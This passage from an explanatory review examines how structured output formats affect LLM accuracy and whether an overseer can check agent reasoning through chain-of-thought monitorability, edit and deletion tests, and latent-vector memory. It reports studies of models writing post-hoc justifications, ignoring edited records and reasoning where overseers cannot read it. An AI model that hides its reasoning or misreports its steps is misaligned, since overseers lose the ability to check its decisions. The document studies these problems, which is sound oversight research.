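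The experiments tested eleven open models and compared rules that fix only the format of an answer with rules that also exclude impossible answers. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, for example, the second kind of rule accepted only four-letter strings. For six Qwen models that reasoned freely before a second call extracted the answer, enforcing both kinds of rule raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Across the experiments, the gains from excluding impossible answers reached 17.4% and were more consistent than the gains from format rules.

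The same test compared a JSON reasoning field with free reasoning followed by reformatting, both with enforcement:

| Model | Reasoning field in JSON | Free reasoning, then reformatting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 89.9% |

Four of the six models did much better with free reasoning, but a larger model, Qwen3-32B, did the reformatting, which may have helped. The JSON results for the last two models varied widely with the wording of the task (standard deviations of 28 and 27 points), so a developer who tests only one prompt could greatly overestimate or underestimate them.

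Different scoring rules may explain why Nguyen and colleagues found a gain from enforcement where Lee and colleagues found a small loss. Geng and colleagues describe how a decoder that blocks the comma in a number can lead a model to output 890000 instead of 89,000. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format, so under their rule 89,000 was already an error and blocking the comma doesn't lower the score. Lee and colleagues used a language model to check whether each mathematics answer was equivalent to the right one. Such a judge would accept 89,000 but reject 890000, so blocking the comma would add an error.

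The effect also depends on the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result is the opposite of Lee and colleagues' main finding. A possible reason is that enforcement changes little when a model already follows the format, and Llama-3.1-8B often doesn't. In Sun and colleagues' table method, it completed none of 100 tasks because it couldn't follow the schema.

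Other researchers find almost no effect of format. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on eight datasets, with output in prose, JSON, XML and YAML. In every format, they asked for reasoning and then an answer. They also varied the role that the instructions gave the model. After combining the results statistically, they found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

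The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, the format had a statistically significant effect in two of the 24, about as many as chance might produce. JSON lowered the score for tracking shuffled objects from 0.992 to 0.965, and YAML raised the score for joining last letters from 0.940 to 0.977. But the tests could have missed real effects, since even JSON's increase in accuracy from 0.250 to 0.330 on questions about running computer systems was not significant.

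GPT-4o also scored at least 94% in prose on three of the eight datasets, which leaves little room for a format to do harm. Fan likewise found that JSON changed scores by no more than 4 points on easy school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues report that a researcher named Kurt repeated the 2024 experiments and found that structured output improved the results. Kurt blamed the original losses on prompts that asked for different things in prose and in JSON.

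From these results, a short schema with a reasoning field looks safe for easy tasks and for recent closed models. The risk is highest when a small open model has to fill in a long schema on a hard task. The losses vary so much that developers should measure them with the model, schema and token limit their agent will use.

### Tasks that suit a table

A table can also improve accuracy when its columns match the problem. Sun and colleagues compared reasoning in a table with reasoning in text, letting the model check and revise its work in both cases. One task was to find a meeting time that fits everybody's calendar, and the others were mathematics problems:

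| Model and task | Direct answer | Text, with checking | Table, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scheduling | 64.0% | 69.4% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, scheduling | 36.2% | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o, MATH500 | 75.0% | 72.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH500 | 65.4% | 63.4% | 47.8% |

The people, times and conditions in a schedule all fit typed columns, but an algebra solution may need a different kind of step on every line. The table method did solve about 16% of the MATH500 problems that GPT-4o had missed in text (4.4% of the whole set, out of 27.4%), but a second run of the text method would probably have solved some of those too.

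Accuracy also varied with the table's shape. When GPT-4o designed a table with a row for each participant's availability, it was right in 80.3% of cases, compared with 72.9% when it put everything in one row. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with one row. The models chose their own schemas, so they may have used one kind of table more often on easier problems, which would skew the comparison.

The best case for structure comes from causal reasoning. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) has models use a written summary of a CPDAG, a causal diagram with an arrow between two variables where the evidence settles which causes the other, and a plain line where either direction is possible. With the summary, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 93.55% to 95.81%. Its F1 score on the "yes" answers, which combines the share of correct "yes" cases it found with the share of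 its own "yes" answers that were right, rose from 77.48 to 86.48. A two-turn version in prose scored only 67.55.

The plain line, like the "alternatives" list described earlier, records that one of two things is true. But the experiment tested the whole summary, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from being able to leave a direction unspecified.

### A tool whose only argument is text

An agent that works through tools may need to reason between calls as well as before its first one. In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a "think" tool for this purpose. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces its definition, which without the descriptions is:

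```json
{
  "name": "think",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"thought": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["thought"]
  }
}
```

The tool only adds the text to the log, where the model can read it before its next action. This lets the model write free text in a system that otherwise accepts only typed calls. After reading a log, the outage agent could use the tool to compare two explanations before updating the record.

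Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service. Under an airline's rules, the share of tasks completed at the first attempt rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when the model had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about requests. Anthropic didn't test those examples without the tool, so the gain can't be credited to the text field alone. Under a shop's simpler rules, the tool alone raised the share from 0.783 to 0.812. In software repair, the tool improved results by 1.6% on average. Anthropic found no benefit for single tool calls or simple instructions.

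In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the post recommending extended thinking, its separate thinking channel, over the tool in most cases. The note says that extended thinking has improved and gives similar benefits with better integration. But in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, extended thinking outputs only a summary of the reasoning, while the tool puts the model's own text straight into the log. An overseer may therefore have a reason to keep the tool even if extended thinking gives better answers, though either text may be incomplete.

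### What right answers can't show about doubt

Apart from the writing tasks, all these tests expect one definite answer to each question. An agent that wrote "database on A or network on B" would score nothing, even if the evidence supported exactly that. A drop in accuracy may mean that the format left too little room for reasoning, especially if accuracy recovers when the model reasons first, but truncation or an unfamiliar grammar could equally cause it. We can't tell from the drop whether the model lost track of an alternative, a supposition or a doubt.

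The logic puzzles come closest, because a solver has to keep several possibilities open until the clues eliminate them. If formats were especially bad for such reasoning, scores should have dropped most on the puzzles. But the open models had more significant losses on mathematics than on the puzzles, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on the puzzles with a format than without one. The schemas included a text field where the models could track the possibilities, though, so these results show little about typed fields alone.

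Reasoning first also doesn't change what the typed fields can hold. An agent may conclude in prose that two explanations remain and then have to record only one cause and one host. The final record will be wrong however good the reasoning was, unless the schema has something like an "alternatives" list. If the schema has such a list but gives the agent no room to reason, the agent might never find the second explanation.

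A developer could test the two problems separately with outage logs of similar length and difficulty, half of which leave one explanation and half of which leave two. The agent would process every log in each of the four arrangements, once with a flat schema and once with an "alternatives" list. A record would count as correct if it allows exactly the explanations that the logs allow. If free reasoning improves results on both kinds of log, the agent lacked room to think. If results on the logs with two explanations improve only when the schema has the list, the problem was that the flat schema couldn't record both.

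## Checking whether the reasoning has left the record

Suppose the outage agent correctly writes "database" and "A", but could only have ruled out the network fault on B by comparing timestamps in two logs. The record has no field for that comparison, so the agent must have made it somewhere else:

| Where the comparison took place | What an overseer can inspect |
|---|---|
| A free-text field, such as "notes" | The words, though a program can't check what they mean |
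| A thinking channel, before the model began the record | The full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the provider |
| Inside the model, which wrote none of it down | Activations, if the overseer has access to the model |
| Learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model passes to its next step instead of text | The numbers, with a program that can interpret them |

A model's design affects how much it can work out without writing. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. Several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

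### Reaching the answer from the record alone

One test is to give the record to a second reader who hasn't seen the logs. If the reader can't work out why the agent restarted the database on A, the record lacks something the decision depended on. If the reader can, the record supports the decision, though the agent may have reached it another way. A reader who also had the logs might solve the problem from scratch and not notice the gap.

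Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, turned this idea into two scores for written reasoning. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades each from 0 to 4. Its instructions include examples about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, where the question is in English and asks for the longest side:

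| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the sum | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

By this standard the outage record would score close to zero for coverage, because it contains the conclusion and none of the steps.

To check the grader, the researchers damaged good reasoning on purpose. Legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum when they encoded the text or filled it with nonsense, and coverage fell when they deleted steps. They then graded five models on hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam:

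| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading, so the researchers repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found similar results. Qwen3 again had the lowest scores, at 93.6% and 94.0%.

These scores cover only correct answers to difficult questions. Emmons and colleagues chose such questions because a model probably has to write out its reasoning to solve them, whereas on an easy question the text may be a justification added afterwards. Much of an agent's record-keeping is similarly easy, so high scores on hard exams don't carry over to it. The researchers also graded the models' full internal reasoning, so an overseer who receives only a summary can't repeat the test.

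Coverage doesn't measure whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. A text can get full marks even if part of it contradicts the final answer, as long as the necessary steps are there. Emmons and colleagues don't present the scores as a test of models that try to hide their reasoning. They also advise developers not to train on the scores, since a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

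A reader can also conclude too quickly that a reason is missing. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the steps never mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

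### Editing an entry

A record may contain enough reasoning and still not influence the agent. To test this, a developer can change an entry, let the agent continue and see whether its decision changes to match. If the developer changes the host from A to B and the agent still restarts A, the agent is getting the host from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the logs.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on structured records with twelve open models. They used four tasks in which the record implies exactly one decision, so a program could compute the right response to every edit. In chemistry grading, for example, the model marks each item of a rubric as true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to the grade. The table gives the share of cases in which the decision matched the record, for the two largest models:

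| Task and record | Llama-3.1 70B, before the edit | Llama-3.1 70B, before and after | Qwen3-235B, before the edit | Qwen3-235B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading, rubric | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking, answers to sub-questions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking a statement against a table, query | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output, trace of variables | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

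Across the twelve models, the second figure was lower by about 20 percentage points on three tasks and by about 7 on the table task. The largest drop was Qwen3-235B's on program output. A strong model can work out what a short program does from the code and the input, without the trace. An overseer who checked only whether the trace agreed with the answer would have found agreement in 74% of cases and might have assumed the trace produced the answer.

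A model can be right to ignore an edit. In half of the test design, the researchers put an error into a correct record while the model could still see the original task, so a careful model might reject the error. But the models generally followed these planted errors more often than they followed corrections to their own mistakes. A doctor or engineer who edits a record to correct it needs the opposite. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because only cases the model had got wrong needed a correction, and those may have been harder.

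Stronger instructions helped little, but training the models to follow edited records helped a lot. The problem also largely disappeared when the model passed the record to a tool that computed the decision. For the outage, a program could likewise use a fixed rule to choose the repair from the "cause" and "host" fields, so that changing the host would always change the repair. The repair would then depend on the record, but the overseer still couldn't see how the agent settled on "database".

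Written reasoning does drive decisions in some systems. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a navigation model that writes its reasoning before it acts. In one test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed text. In another, they reversed the direction the reasoning recommended but kept it plausible. They conclude that the written reasoning causes the decision.

However, editing text can exaggerate its influence, because the model may read the altered word and adapt to it even if it hadn't relied on the original. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with a change inside the model. Qwen3-4B had to follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each intermediate result. In one test, the researchers replaced a written result with a different one. In the other, they left the word alone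 but replaced the model's activations at that word with activations from a run where the step had a different result.

The text edit produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, and changing the activations did so in 76.9%. Changing activations at a random position did so in only 11.3%. Altering the original fact in the prompt worked in only 83% of cases, so the written steps carried nearly all the influence that this method could detect. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its written steps much less as the chains grew. Its rate under the activation test fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six, while the rates for text edits were 9 to 19 points higher.

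Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating a score from text edits as an upper limit. They tested two small models on artificial lookup tasks and prompted them to write every step, so the percentages may not hold for an agent that reads real logs.

### Removing the free text

Deleting the "notes" field and measuring accuracy again tests whether the agent needs the field. If accuracy falls, the field may have given the model information or space to reason, or the change of format alone may have lowered accuracy.

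For a deletion test to be informative, the developer has to remove enough of the written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single reasoning step hardly ever had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. If the agent's note and its "reason" field both mention the timestamps, deleting only one proves little. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis and, in a separate test, inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. On its tasks, models often reasoned post hoc, meaning that the text justified an answer they had already settled on.

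If accuracy stays the same without the notes, the agent may not have needed to reason, for example because it only had to copy the failed host's name from a log. Or it may have compared the timestamps without writing anything down. The typed fields and the accuracy look the same in both cases. Without the notes, the overseer loses nothing in the first case, but in the second loses the only chance to check a step that the repair depended on.

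Some evidence suggests that models do the same computation with and without written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. Disabling these shared features had almost the same effect on the written reasoning as disabling every feature active during it. Features that appeared only with written reasoning added nothing. Writing may still help by letting the model reuse the shared features over successive steps.

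A third condition, in which the model gives only the final answer, narrows things down. Suppose an agent chooses the right repair at these invented rates:

| Typed fields and notes | Typed fields only | Repair only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | The agent needed the notes |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | The typed fields gave it enough room |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | It needed no writing, so both readings remain |

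The developer can distinguish between the two readings in the last row by preparing two sets of logs. In the first set, the failed host's name appears in a log. In the second, the agent can identify the host only by comparing timestamps. If the agent still chooses the right repair on the second set without writing anything, it must have made the comparison internally, provided there is no shortcut in the logs, such as one host failing in most of the examples.

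### How readable models' reasoning is now

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes described written reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight. They warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and asked developers to consider how design decisions affect what an overseer can read. Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

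In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card for the next version, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring was less effective in some tests than it had been for GPT-6 Astra.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It examines how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write, though OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training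 on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, the outage agent's accuracy would more often hold without the notes, and that result would be less reassuring.

Training may be able to reverse part of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less readable, and in other models it made the text more relevant to the final answer. But a text can be informative about an output without having caused it. For example, a note that only announces the repair would predict it perfectly.

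### Moving hypotheses into vectors on purpose

Some designers deliberately store the agent's beliefs in a form other than text. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that written beliefs waste space because they repeat shared evidence for every hypothesis. If an agent looking for a laptop has ruled out the dresser, and the laptop could be on the bed, in the drawer or on the shelf, a written list of the three candidates has to mention the dresser three times. If the list has a length limit, the agent must drop either evidence or candidates.

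This is true of a list of self-contained candidates. But the outage record with an "alternatives" list already stores the downtime, a shared fact, once, outside the list. So the argument is stronger against prose summaries and separate candidate entries than against written records in general.

LAMB stores the shared evidence in one part, called Common, and the differences between hypotheses in eight vectors, called Deltas. Each Delta has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every action, the system goes through these steps:

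1. Each hypothesis has given the observed outcome a probability. The system takes the logarithm of that probability and subtracts the average over all the hypotheses, which gives a relative evidence score.
2. It updates Common from the latest action and observation, without consulting the hypotheses.
3. It updates each Delta from its old value, the previous Common state, the new observation and the evidence score.
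4. It computes new weights from the updated vectors.
5. It converts everything into twelve tokens, four for Common and eight for the Deltas, and puts them in front of the current observation. A version of Qwen3-8B reads them and chooses the next action.

Suppose a mug is in the cabinet or the sink, and the agent finds the cabinet empty. If this outcome had a probability of 0.1 under the "cabinet" hypothesis and 0.9 under the "sink" hypothesis, the logarithms are −2.30 and −0.11, with an average of −1.20. Subtracting the average gives evidence scores of −1.10 and +1.10. A learned function uses these scores to set the weights, so the weights don't have to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

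During training, the system also has to predict facts about the simulated house, using this formula:

```
probability of a situation  =  sum over hypotheses of
                               weight × product of the hypothesis's probabilities for each fact
```

If the two hypotheses have equal weight and each predicts the mug's location with certainty, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 to each place and zero to both or neither. Treating the facts as independent, as the flat outage record did, would give "both" and "neither" a probability of 0.25 each. Ding and colleagues note that the formula alone can't exclude impossible situations, because the hypotheses' learned predictions may be poor.

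They compared LAMB with PABU, which keeps a written summary of progress and selected observations, and AgentEvol, which keeps the raw history. All three had training on the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash read the full history without such training:

| Test | LAMB | PABU | AgentEvol | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks completed in 30 actions | 92.5% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| ScienceWorld, tasks completed | 83.5% | 61.5% | 39.5% | 72.5% |
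| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid), progress | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Crafter (a survival game), progress | 58.6% | 32.3% | 39.1% | 50.9% |

LAMB also used fewer tokens than PABU on ALFWorld and took 19 seconds per task, compared with PABU's 42. Some other baselines did surprisingly badly, including BeliefMem, which completed only 6.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. It completed far more in its developers' own test with a larger model, so its low score here may reflect the setup more than the method.

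The removal tests cast doubt on whether the gain comes from abandoning text. When the researchers replaced Common and the Deltas with twelve tokens without that structure, success on ALFWorld fell to 46.5%, far below PABU's written summary. It was 86.0% without the Deltas and 91.5% without Common. A version that received no belief tokens still completed 80.0% of the tasks, so most of them hardly needed the memory. A comparison with a written record that has shared facts and a list of alternatives would settle the matter, but the experiments don't include one.

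PABU's most frequent mistake supports the same conclusion. About 20% of its actions on ALFWorld repeated an action that had just failed, without fixing the cause, while LAMB never did this. Ding and colleagues explain that a written summary typically records that the agent acted, but often omits whether the action failed or why. A typed field for each action's outcome might prevent many of these retries and would stay readable.

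### What an overseer can read from the vectors

An overseer of LAMB can still read every action and observation. The weights are also ordinary numbers, but a weight of 0.7 is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which hypothesis it belongs to.

A trained program can recover some of the evidence. The researchers replayed 48 sequences in which the agent saw something in one place and then took up to eight actions that never mentioned that place. After eight actions, a linear probe using Common alone picked the original observation out of four candidates in 98.4% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. In another test with 24 cases, LAMB and a plain transcript both scored 100%, while a model that read PABU's summary scored 33%. The vectors therefore preserved evidence that the summary had lost, but so did the transcript, which anyone can read. In each test the probe also had a list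 of candidates to choose from, so an overseer who doesn't already suspect a particular observation can't simply use it to find out what the agent remembers.

The hypotheses are harder to read. The researchers fed each Delta to the language model by itself and noted the ten most likely words at every layer. The overlap between pairs of Deltas fell from 74% at the first layer to 31% at the last, which suggests that their content differs but doesn't show what it is. In a case study, the researchers describe the vectors in English, with "The lamp is on dresser 1" in Common and the possible locations of a bowl in the Deltas. But they also say that the design doesn't guarantee a unique division of meaning between the parts, so an overseer shouldn't treat such descriptions as entries in a log.

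Developers can apply the editing and removal tests to vectors too. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how to test models that reason in vectors by replacing one step or stopping the reasoning early, then checking whether the answer changes. It also examines whether competing answers remain in the intermediate steps. These tests can show that a vector affects the answer, but they don't translate the vector into a claim that a person could dispute.

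The vectors also contain no justifications. If one of the outage logs turns out to be false, it will already have altered Common and all eight Deltas, and a program has no links for tracing those changes back to the log. The developer would have to delete the log from the saved observations and rerun all the episode's updates.
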